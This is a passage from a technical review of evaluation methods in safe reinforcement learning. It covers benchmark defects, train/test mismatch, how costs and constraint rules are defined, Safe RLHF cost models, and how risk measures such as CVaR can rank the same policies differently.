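The last defect was that the documented observations did not match the actual ones. The specification listed 17 numbers, including four about the power available at the stations, but the neural networks received only 13. Moumni and colleagues trained networks of both sizes and gave them the same 499 situations. The two sizes chose different stations about 16% of the time, but the team found no statistically significant difference in waiting times, completed charges, energy delivered or cars served.

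They then tested whether the shared random number generator had affected the older experiment's conclusion that the two versions of DQN's reward did not differ significantly. They ran 56 new simulations, half with the shared generator and half with separate generators, and kept everything else the same. The sequence of station failures differed in all 28 matched pairs, which confirms that sharing the generator changed the environment, but correcting this defect did not change the conclusion.

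This finding offers limited reassurance, because no effect could have reached significance after correction, however large it was. With seven seeds per condition, the smallest p-value that Moumni and colleagues' two-sided test can produce is 2/128, or about 0.016. They ran eight tests and corrected for that number, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00625 to count as significant. The uncorrected results also give little sign of an effect, since the smallest p-value was 0.22, but a test with seven seeds could easily miss a moderate effect. Moumni and colleagues say that the result does not prove equivalence and does not show that other comparisons made with the old code are sound.

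The audit shows that such defects can go unnoticed even in a benchmark with several seeds and formal statistical tests, but it covers a single project, so it doesn't establish how common they are. When the team later rebuilt the benchmark and applied a checklist based on the audit, they found two more defects. One kept cars at the charging stations after they had finished charging, so the stations stayed permanently full.

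### When the test differs from the training

An environment without errors can still rest on an assumption that fails when someone uses the agent. McFadden and colleagues tested this with MiniCAGE, a simulated office network of 13 computers in which a defending agent tries to stop an attacker from reaching a critical server. The best possible score is zero. The agent loses points for each compromised computer and each computer it restores, and it loses the most, 10 points, for each successful attack on the server.

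The first experiment changed which side moves first in each round. Defenders trained and tested with the defender moving first scored −17.2 on average, but the same defenders scored −72.7 when the attacker moved first in the test. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first dropped much less, from −15.8 to −21.0, when the defender moved first in the test. Real attackers do not take turns, so the order is purely a modelling choice, yet changing it made one group of defenders look about four times worse.

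The experiments also used two attacker strategies. One attacker heads straight for the critical server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. The table gives the average scores.

| Attacker in training | Tested on direct attacker | Tested on wandering attacker | Tested on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mix | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

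A study that trained and tested only on the direct attacker would report −19.0, and readers could not know that the score falls to −104.1 against the other attacker. Training on both attackers protects against the worst results, but these defenders do worse against each attacker than defenders trained on that attacker alone. On the mixed test, they score 1.2 points higher than defenders trained only on the direct attacker, a difference well within the margin of error.

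These scores measure damage to a network, and none of the agents had a cost limit. The same problem would arise with one, since an agent that stays within the limit under its training conditions may exceed it under slightly different ones.

The reviewers' description also leaves the turn order unclear. They give the original order as defender first in their account of the experiment, but they have the attacker acting first in their appendix on the environment. Someone rebuilding MiniCAGE from the text would have to guess, and the result for defenders trained to move first is −17.2 under one order and −72.7 under the other.

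## What counts as a constraint violation?

Two teams that train in the same environment can still score the same behaviour differently. Before calculating any average, each team has to decide which events incur a cost, how large each cost is, and whether the cost limit applies to a single step or to the whole episode.

### Which events earn a cost, and how much?

Safety Gym includes five kinds of object to avoid: hazard areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The environment's designer decides which of these count as unsafe. At each step, the software reports a separate cost for each kind that counts, plus a combined figure. By default, each of these costs is 0 or 1, so nudging a vase receives the same cost as knocking it across the floor.

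In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combine every kind of harm into a single 0-or-1 cost with a single limit, although a constrained Markov decision process allows several costs, each with its own limit. Under a combined limit of 25, a robot can reach the limit through vases alone or hazards alone, and the score does not show which. If the vases stood for people, a designer would presumably want a separate, much lower limit for them.

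Costs can also grow with severity. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, and in most of them a worse accident has a higher cost. In one task, the agent has to climb down into a cave. Falls of up to 96 game units do no damage, and each further unit reduces the agent's health by 0.1 points. The cost is the health lost, so it is 10 for a fall of 196 units and 20 for a fall of 296 units. A 0-or-1 cost would be the same for both falls.

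When a task involves more than one kind of harm, a severity-based cost has to weight them against each other. In another *HASARD* task, the agent shoots explosive barrels while neutral creatures wander about. The cost is the number of creatures killed plus 0.04 for each health point that the agent loses. The agent starts with 100 points, so losing all of them adds 4 to the cost, the same as killing four creatures. Wounding a creature without killing it adds nothing, although the paper's overview of the task describes the cost as damaging entities.

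In a third task, the agent incurs a cost for carrying too many weapons. It incurs the full cost of the excess weight at any step when it picks up a weapon while overloaded, and a tenth of that at every other overloaded step. The task is hard to rebuild from the paper because the appendix gives two different lists of weights. The heaviest weapon weighs 1.0 in one list and 6.0 in the other.

Industrial planning tasks raise a different question about whether to penalise an agent for harm that the software prevented. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such tasks, two of which involve scheduling production in a chemical plant. In these two, the cost includes penalties for stock levels outside their bounds, for using unavailable equipment, and for breaking other rules of the process. It also includes a penalty for the gap between the action the agent proposed and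 the feasible action the environment carried out instead. This last penalty may discourage the agent from relying on corrections, but it means readers can't interpret the total cost as the amount of harm done.

The same event can be a cost in one task and a loss of reward in another. In *SafeOR-Gym*, unmet demand for electricity lowers the reward when the task is scheduling power generators, but adds to the cost when the task is planning new generators and power lines. An agent that leaves customers without power could therefore have a perfect safety record in the scheduling task but not in the planning task.

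### Seven ways to write the rule

The survey by Wachi and colleagues sets out seven common rules for bounding the cost. The table gives them in the notation used earlier, where c is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. It also uses s for the state at step t, U for a set of unsafe states and dₜ for a limit that can change from step to step. "Always" means with probability 1.

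| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average episode total | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$ |
| Average number of unsafe steps | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t \in U)\right] \le d$ |
| Chance of any unsafe step | $\mathbb{P}\left[s_t \in U \text{ for some } t\right] \le d$ |
| Average cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ |
| Episode total, always | $\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t \le d\right] = 1$ |
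| Cost at each step, always, fixed limit | $\mathbb{P}[c_t \le d] = 1$ for every $t$ |
| Cost at each step, always, changing limit | $\mathbb{P}[c_t \le d_t] = 1$ for every $t$ |

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A changing limit suits tasks such as driving on a road where the speed limit varies.

The "always" rules usually produce safer agents that earn less reward, and Wachi and colleagues recommend choosing a rule according to how much safety the problem requires. Convenience probably also influences the choice. About half of the algorithms in their table of representative work use the average episode total, and public software libraries mostly implement either that rule or the "episode total, always" rule, so researchers who start from existing code will often inherit one of these two.

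### Which rules can be converted into which?

Wachi and colleagues call one kind of constraint transformable into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that exactly the same policies satisfy. For example, a limit on unsafe steps becomes a limit on the episode's total cost if every unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other state has a cost of 0. A fixed limit at each step can also be converted to a changing limit, because it is a special case of one.

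Converting an episode total into a rule for each step takes more work. The method is to track the remaining budget b, which starts at the limit and shrinks as the agent incurs costs:

$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget to the next step's terms, where a given cost counts for less. The episode total stays within d exactly when the cost at every step is no larger than the budget remaining at that step, so the "episode total, always" rule becomes the "each step, always" rule with a changing limit. The same argument applied to averages turns the rule about the average episode total into one about the average cost at each step.

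The conversion requires that costs are never negative. If some steps had negative costs, an agent's total cost could exceed the limit partway through an episode and fall back below it by the end, which would violate the per-step constraint but not the episode constraint.

Step limits can match an episode limit only if they depend on the cost the policy has already accumulated in that episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the total must not exceed 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step and another only at the second, so both are acceptable. A schedule of step limits fixed in advance must allow a cost of 1 at each step to accept both policies, but it then also accepts a policy with a total cost of 2. A reader therefore cannot use one paper's episode limit to work out the step limit that another paper should have used.

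The survey has no exact conversion for the rule that limits the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode. It has only a stricter substitute, which limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Without discounting, the probability is at most this average, so keeping the average below 0.05 guarantees a probability below 5%. But the substitute can be much too strict. A robot that enters a hazard in 2% of episodes and stays for 30 steps each time has a 2% chance of an unsafe episode, but it averages 0.6 unsafe steps per episode, 12 times the substitute's limit.

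The survey gives no way to convert between constraints on averages and constraints that must always hold. If the total never exceeds a limit d, its average can't exceed d either. But a policy that meets the limit on average may not always meet it.

### One robot, four verdicts

Suppose a robot spends 30 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. It might do this in a single visit or in 30 visits of one step each. The table shows scores for both patterns, with the single visit either at the start of the episode or halfway through. The one-step visits begin at the first step and are 33 steps apart. The discount factor is 0.99.

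| Rule | One visit, at the start | One visit, from step 500 | 30 short visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step in a hazard | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Episode total, limit 25 | 30, fails | 30, fails | 30, fails |
| Discounted total, limit 25 | 26.0, fails | 0.17, passes | 3.5, passes |
| Separate entries | 1 | 1 | 30 |

The plain total is the same for all three patterns. The discounted total is about 150 times larger for an early visit than for a late one, although the robot does the same thing in the same hazard. Discounting makes sense for money, or when an episode might end at any moment, but it is hard to see why running over a person should matter less because it happens eight minutes into a shift.

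Counting entries distinguishes the single long visit from the 30 short ones. Whether this is better depends on what the hazard represents. If it is a patch of radiation, the harm depends on the time spent there, so total time is the better measure. If it is a corridor where people walk, each entry is a new chance of a collision, and 30 entries may be far worse than one long stay.

A robot can also satisfy a per-step rule while being unsafe in every episode. Suppose it spends 30 steps of each 1,000-step episode in a hazard, scattered at random, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Its average cost at any given step is 0.03, which is within a limit of 0.05, but it violates a rule that no step may be unsafe. A paper that reports "step-wise safety" should specify which rule it uses.

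### Harm during training

The rules so far apply to a single policy, but an agent may try thousands of unsafe policies before it settles on a safe one. If all the training takes place in simulation, the harm along the way isn't real and only the final policy matters. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because some situations, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate. They therefore wanted to measure harm during training too.

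Few methods guarantee safety during training. In Wachi and colleagues' table, only one of the 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment and limit the average total cost per episode has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Seven of the eight algorithms that set a fixed limit on every step have one.

Some earlier papers compared methods by their training curves, and others counted how often each agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, the average training episode is within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

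"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety during training by the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. It calls this choice "potentially controversial" and defends it on three grounds. A lower cost rate corresponds directly to fewer unsafe events. Unlike the total cost, the cost rate allows some comparison between training runs of different lengths. It also includes all the harm, whereas a measure of the excess over the limit ignores everything below the limit, even though equal amounts of cost usually represent equal risk.

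They also concede that cost rate has two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady run is clearly preferable. In a very long run, early harm can have little effect on the average.

The second weakness can be serious. Suppose an agent has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.01 after that. If training stops after 2 million steps, its overall cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit. If training continues to 10 million steps, the overall rate falls to 0.019 and the agent appears to have trained safely, even though its total cost has risen from 110,000 to 190,000. Papers could avoid this problem by reporting the total cost and the number of training steps alongside the rate.

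Ray and colleagues use the cost rate only to help rank agents whose final policies meet the limit. They place every agent whose final policy breaks the limit below all of these. Applied strictly, this rule would rank an agent that caused very little harm in training but finished with a mean cost of 25.1 below one that caused a great deal of harm and finished at 24.9.

### Training on one rule and scoring on another

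In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded data instead of acting, so it can avoid causing harm during training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an offline method called FOCAL. It defines a violation differently for training and for the results.

FOCAL's training works step by step. It gives each state a violation score h, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has any cost at all. It then estimates the worst score that the best possible policy would meet from that state onwards:

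$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible if V is zero or less, which means that some policy could avoid every future violation. Because the formula takes the maximum rather than the sum, a single unavoidable unsafe step is enough to make a state infeasible. FOCAL learns to increase the return in states it estimates to be feasible and to reduce the violation in the others, staying close to the recorded actions in both.

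For their results, Keswani and colleagues switched to the standard scoring of DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. It counts a policy as safe if its average total cost per episode is at most 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and at most 5 for the others. They say they did this to allow comparison with earlier methods, and that the results do not measure safety at every step.

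FOCAL passes on all 26 tasks by this standard, but its average cost rounds to zero on only 10 of them. On the other 16, it committed unsafe acts in at least some test episodes, so it broke the rule it had trained on. On the harder of the two button-pressing tasks with a car, for example, its normalised cost was 0.91, or an average cost of 9.1 per episode. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

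The scoring rule also affects how FOCAL compares with FISOR, an earlier method that trains on the same kind of feasibility. Both methods pass all nine driving tasks, so they tie if we count passes, and their average normalised returns are almost the same (0.35 for FOCAL and 0.36 for FISOR). But FOCAL's average normalised cost is 0.70 and FISOR's is 0.25, so someone who cares about every unsafe step would probably prefer FISOR.

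Comparability with older papers is a good reason to use the standard score, but Keswani and colleagues could also have reported the share of test episodes with no unsafe step, which would have tested what FOCAL trains for.

### Costs learned from human judgements

In all these examples, a programmer wrote the cost function. This is difficult for language models, because no simple formula can determine whether a paragraph is harmful. Developers often fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model on people's preferences to score responses and uses its scores as the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model that learns to score harm.

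Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared two responses to the same prompt and judged which was more harmful. For each pair, the cost model learns by minimising

$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here C_w and C_l are the scores of the more harmful and less harmful responses. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes C_w above C_l. The remaining terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero is the boundary between them.

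The resulting cost has no physical unit, and a cost of 2 does not mean twice as much harm as a cost of 1. An observer can count steps in a hazard, but this cost reflects how people compare responses. If two scores differ by 1, the model predicts odds of about 2.7 to 1 that annotators would judge the higher-scoring response more harmful.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They instead required the average cost plus an adjustable margin to be zero or less. This is a considerably different rule, because safe responses have negative costs and can cancel out harmful ones. With no margin, one response with a cost of 9 and nine responses with a cost of −1 average zero and meet the constraint. Harmless steps in Safety Gym have a cost of 0, so they can lower the average but never cancel a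 violation. Negative costs also rule out the remaining-budget conversion.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the cost model itself can go wrong, because the comparisons may overpower the labels. Their toy example has two responses that are both labelled safe, but annotators always judge the second to be more harmful. The first has a fixed score of −0.9. The comparisons push the second response's score up, away from −0.9, while its label pushes it down, below zero. With N comparisons and K labels, the two forces balance when

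$$\sigma(C_2) = \frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C_2 - C_1}}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two responses. Pandit and colleagues assume that K responses produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses give 10 comparisons and N/K is 2. The balance is then at a score of about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero although the label says "safe".

This example depends on some generous assumptions. It treats all 10 pairs as the same comparison, although each response appears in only four of them. It also holds the first score at −0.9. If that score could move, the model could satisfy both the comparisons and the labels by lowering both scores and keeping a gap between them.

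Dai and colleagues' formula includes both labels with every comparison, so 10 comparisons would include 10 copies of the second response's label, not five. The balance is then at half of the first score, or −0.45, which is safe. The toy example shows that rankings and labels can have opposite effects, but it does not show that the published training method turns safe responses into unsafe ones.

Pandit and colleagues also give examples of real misjudgements, which are more convincing. One response, labelled "safe", refuses to help someone obtain sensitive government data and warns that "social engineering is dangerous and unethical". The Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.70, which counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. A few selected examples are not enough to establish how often this happens, and the team that presented them was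 proposing a replacement.

The replacement uses a different definition of harm and a different scale. It learns only from labels, which mark a response as unsafe if it contains information that could assist wrongdoing, whatever the user's intentions. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and it gave the same refusal 0.35, which counts as safe. Dai and colleagues treat any score above zero as unsafe, so a cost limit for one model cannot be applied to the other.

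## Why do different risk measures rank the same policies differently?

After deciding what incurs a cost, a team must choose a risk measure to summarise the total costs of its test episodes. Different measures discard different information about the episodes, so two teams can disagree about which policy is safest from the same episodes.

### What each measure calculates

The table defines the most common measures, where Z is the total cost of one episode.

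| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ | Average cost per episode |
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])^2\right]$ | Average squared distance from the mean |
| Violation probability | $\mathbb{P}[Z > x]$ | Share of episodes that cost more than x |
| Value at risk (VaR) | $\mathrm{VaR}_q(Z)=\min\{z : \mathbb{P}[Z\le z]\ge q\}$ | Lowest cost that at least a share q of episodes stay within |
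| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$ | Average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes |

A limit on the violation probability, such as "at most 5% of episodes may have a cost above 25", is a chance constraint. It is equivalent to requiring a 95% VaR of at most 25. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the terms chance constraint and VaR constraint interchangeably, and describes such constraints as particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

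Their chance constraint counts an episode as a violation if its cost equals the threshold, whereas the formula in the table counts only costs above the threshold. The difference can matter in practice because episode costs in Safety Gym's benchmark tasks are whole numbers and Lagrangian methods push them towards the limit, so some episodes may have a cost exactly equal to it.

VaR does not measure how bad the worst episodes are. If 5% of episodes exceed the 95% VaR, the VaR is the same whether those episodes cost 30 or 3,000. CVaR does reflect these costs, and it is easy to calculate. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) calculate it by running 100 test episodes and averaging the ten highest costs.

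The mean and CVaR both belong to a broader family called optimized certainty equivalents, which Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use to write safety constraints. For costs, the general formula is

$$\rho(Z)=\inf_{t}\left\{\,t+\mathbb{E}\left[g(Z-t)\right]\right\}$$

One can think of t as a reserve that a planner sets aside before the episode, and of g as the charge when the actual cost differs from the reserve. The formula uses the reserve that gives the lowest total of reserve and charge. If g(x) = x, the result is the mean. If g(x) is x/α for positive x and 0 otherwise, each unit of cost beyond the reserve counts 1/α times, and the result is CVaR.

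Another choice, g(x) = (e^{θx} − 1)/θ, gives an exponential measure, in which a larger θ puts more weight on very costly episodes. It ranks policies in the same order as one of the earliest risk measures for sequential decisions, from 1972. Chow and colleagues note that its parameter is often hard to choose.

### Three policies in five different orders

Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5%. Policy C has a cost of 0 in 80% of episodes and 26 in the other 20%.

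| Measure | A | B | C | Safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | B, C, A |
| Variance | 0 | 475 | 108 | A, C, B |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0% | 5% | 20% | A, B, C |
| 95% VaR | 10 | 0 | 26 | B, A, C |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 100 | 26 | A, C, B |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10 | 25 | 26 | A, B, C |
| Exponential, θ = 0.01 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.8 | C, B, A |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 10 | 70 | 12.5 | A, C, B |

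These measures produce five of the six possible rankings of the three policies. The choice of measure also affects which policies pass a limit of 25. All three pass on the mean, but only A passes on CVaR over the worst 5%.

The right measure depends on how harm grows with cost. If the cost counts minutes of exposure to something whose effects add up, the mean is appropriate, and B does the least damage over thousands of episodes. If any cost above 25 destroys the robot, the violation probability is appropriate, and it doesn't matter that B's bad episodes have four times the cost of C's. If a cost of 100 is far more than ten times as bad as a cost of 10, CVaR or the exponential measure is a better choice.

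Some of these results are sensitive to the chosen tail level. B has a 95% VaR of 0 only because exactly 95% of its episodes have zero cost, and its 96% VaR is 100. The CVaR ranking of B and C reverses when the tail fraction exceeds about 19%. Variance is a poor safety measure on its own, since a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode would have a variance of 0, the same as A.

### Reversals in published results

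The ranking of real policies also depends on the risk measure. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard methods on the level-1 goal task from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. One of them, SAC-Lagrangian, adds an adjustable penalty to the SAC algorithm.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
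| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO has the lowest mean cost and is the only method within the limit, but it ranks fourth on CVaR. The worst tenth of its episodes account for about 73% of its total cost, and the remaining episodes have an average cost of about 6. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is spread much more evenly, with the worst tenth of episodes accounting for only 23% and the rest averaging 40. CPO is therefore a milder version of policy B. It had also barely learned the task.

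The exact order is somewhat uncertain because most rows average only three training runs, with ten tail episodes in each, and the gap between CPO and FOCOPS is small.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, report a similar reversal on Circle2D, a simple task they designed. The agent's reward increases as it nears the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is off limits. On the level-1 version, CPO had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (6.98 against 9.39) but a higher mean cost over the worst half of episodes (11.87 against 9.95). Both exceeded the cost limit of 5 on both measures, so the choice of measure affected only their ranking.

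If costs are never negative, a reader can put bounds on the tail from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\alpha}$$

A mean cost of 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst 10% of episodes average at most 25, while a mean of 20 guarantees only that they average at most 200. On a box-pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean cost of 20 and averaged 204 over its worst 10% of episodes (the excess over 200 comes from rounding), so nearly all of its cost came from those episodes. It still passes by the usual standard, because its mean is below 25.

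### Why two papers that report "CVaR" may still differ

The number attached to CVaR can be the size of the tail or the size of the rest of the distribution. Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR with a subscript of 0.1 for the average of the worst 10%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also uses the number for the size of the tail, although it calls that number a "confidence level". In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the tail is the worst 1 − α of episodes, so the same average would have a subscript of 0.9.

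Some papers use α inconsistently. Chow and colleagues divide by 1 − α in their formula, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%, but they describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) defines α as the size of the tail, but a few lines later gives a formula in which the tail is 1 − α.

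How a reader interprets α can change whether a policy meets a cost limit, as one of McCarthy and colleagues' tasks shows. An agent can reach its goal by a long path with a fixed cost of 4 or by a short path with a cost of 2, which rises to 20 if a guard is present. The guard appears in 10% or 15% of episodes, depending on the version, and the cost limit is 5. With α = 0.05 as the tail, meaning the worst 5% of episodes, the short path has a CVaR of 20 and exceeds the limit. If a reader took 0.05 to mean the worst 95% of episodes, the short path's CVaR would be 3.9 or 4.8, respectively, which is within the limit.

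When a paper reports CVaR at two levels for the same policy, a reader can work out whether the level is the size of the tail, because a smaller tail always has an average at least as high. One of McCarthy and colleagues' agents has a CVaR of 8.7 at level 0.5 and 11.9 at level 0.25, so in their results the level is the size of the tail.

CVaR can measure the return instead of the cost. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) averages the worst fraction of returns, so higher values are better. A robot that reliably reaches its goals by driving through hazards would score well on this measure and badly on CVaR of cost.

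*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applies CVaR to performance both across repeated episodes of one trained policy and across the final results of separate training runs. With ten training runs, the "worst 10%" across runs is a single run. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses CVaR across episodes to measure the risk of agents that defend computer networks.

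The hardest difference to spot is whether CVaR is applied to whole episodes or step by step. The whole-episode, or static, version adds up each episode's cost and averages the worst totals. The nested version starts from the last decision and works backwards, taking the worst cases at every stage.

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of starting in a crowded room, where it has a 10% chance of a crash with a cost of 100, and nothing else has a cost. It crashes in 1% of episodes, so its static CVaR at the 10% level, which is the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes, is 10. Nested CVaR at the same level first averages the worst 10% of outcomes within each type of room, which gives 100 for the crowded room. It then averages those values over the worst 10% of starting rooms, which are all crowded, so the result is 100, ten times the static CVaR.

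Nested CVaR has the advantage of being consistent over time. The worst 10% of episodes judged from the start may differ from the worst 10% judged from halfway through, so an agent that applies static CVaR at the same level throughout may abandon its own plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a two-stage problem in which this happens. An agent can avoid this by committing at the start to the whole-episode view, or by using nested CVaR. But in the same problem, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

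*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise describes the nested approach as potentially much more conservative and harder to interpret. Nested CVaR can even give different values to policies with the same distribution of total reward. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two such policies, which both have a static CVaR of 0.41 but have nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36.

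Lee and colleagues use a third version, which applies CVaR to individual steps. It amounts to picking a step at random, with later steps less likely because of discounting, and averaging the worst fraction β of such steps. This works well for a quantity such as speed, which can exceed a limit by a little or a lot. When each step costs either 0 or 1, however, the measure reduces to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\beta}\right)$$

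where p is the discounted share of unsafe steps. Below its maximum of 1, it is just the average cost multiplied by a constant. It would therefore rank policies A, B and C in the same order as the mean, provided that their unsafe steps are spread evenly over time.

A paper may also use one measure in training and another in its results. Tetteh and Fleming point out that methods for learning the distribution of costs usually estimate the discounted future cost from the current state, whereas their own tests use undiscounted totals for complete episodes. They add that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses CVaR in training but reports mean cost in its Safety-Gymnasium results.

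### The longest run of unsafe steps

All the measures based on episode totals ignore when the unsafe steps happen within an episode. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of this for training, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Here D is a batch of training episodes, d is the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in episode τ, and l is the length of that episode. The formula takes the highest ratio in each batch and averages it over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate this average separately for each third of training and can restrict it to the worst batches.

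Eckel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two paths through Circle2D that have similar total costs. One path stays in the forbidden area for eight steps in a row, while the other repeatedly crosses the edge but never stays inside for more than three steps. They argue that the second path is better exploration, because long violations do more harm and the agent learns where the boundary is from brief crossings.

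On the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO had the same average cost per training step as WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of cost, but the two methods had very different EMCC values.

| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per training step | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, second third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean cost after training (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

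A value of 0.50 corresponds to 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. EMCC shows a difference that the average cost doesn't, but the last row shows that it doesn't predict whether the final policy is safe. CPO explored more safely than WCSAC by this measure, but its final policy was well over the limit, while WCSAC's had almost no cost.

EMCC can also be low when a policy is unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training on three versions of Circle2D because it had stopped exploring. It took the shortest route through the forbidden area every time, at a cost of about 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

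The comparison between methods has another problem, which the paper does not discuss. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the SAC-based methods, including WCSAC, collected one. The maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode, even if the behaviour is the same. This puts CPO at a disadvantage in the table, but its values are still lower. On a circle task from Safety-Gymnasium, however, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC in the last third of training was 0.58 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 0.21, and batch size may explain part of that gap.

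EMCC also scores one long stay in a hazard as worse than 30 short entries, although the short entries may be worse in the corridor where people walk.

### Should a safety limit apply to the mean or to the tail?

Ray and colleagues object to safety methods that rely only on the return from a single fixed reward, including those that apply risk measures to that return. In their view, such methods conflate doing the task well with doing it safely. A low return could mean that the robot hit someone or merely that it was slow, and a limit on the worst 5% of returns does not distinguish between the two.

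Ray and colleagues' objection concerns the quantity that a team measures, not the statistic it applies, so it is not a defence of the mean. They used mean cost in their experiments, but they state in the same paper that a constrained Markov decision process can include chance and CVaR constraints on the cost.

Lee and colleagues argue that an average is insufficient for high-stakes uses because it neglects rare and possibly catastrophic events. McCarthy and colleagues make the same argument about costs. Both teams keep the safety constraint separate from the task reward, so their proposals are compatible with Ray and colleagues' position.

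In the guard task, limiting mean cost and limiting tail cost should lead to different choices of path. The short path earns more reward, and its mean cost is 3.8 or 4.7, depending on how often the guard appears, so it meets the limit of 5. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean, took the short path in all ten training runs of both versions. An agent that limits cost in the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long path. But WCSAC, which uses this tail measure, found the long path in only 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% when it appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, explores more optimistically and found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs, respectively.

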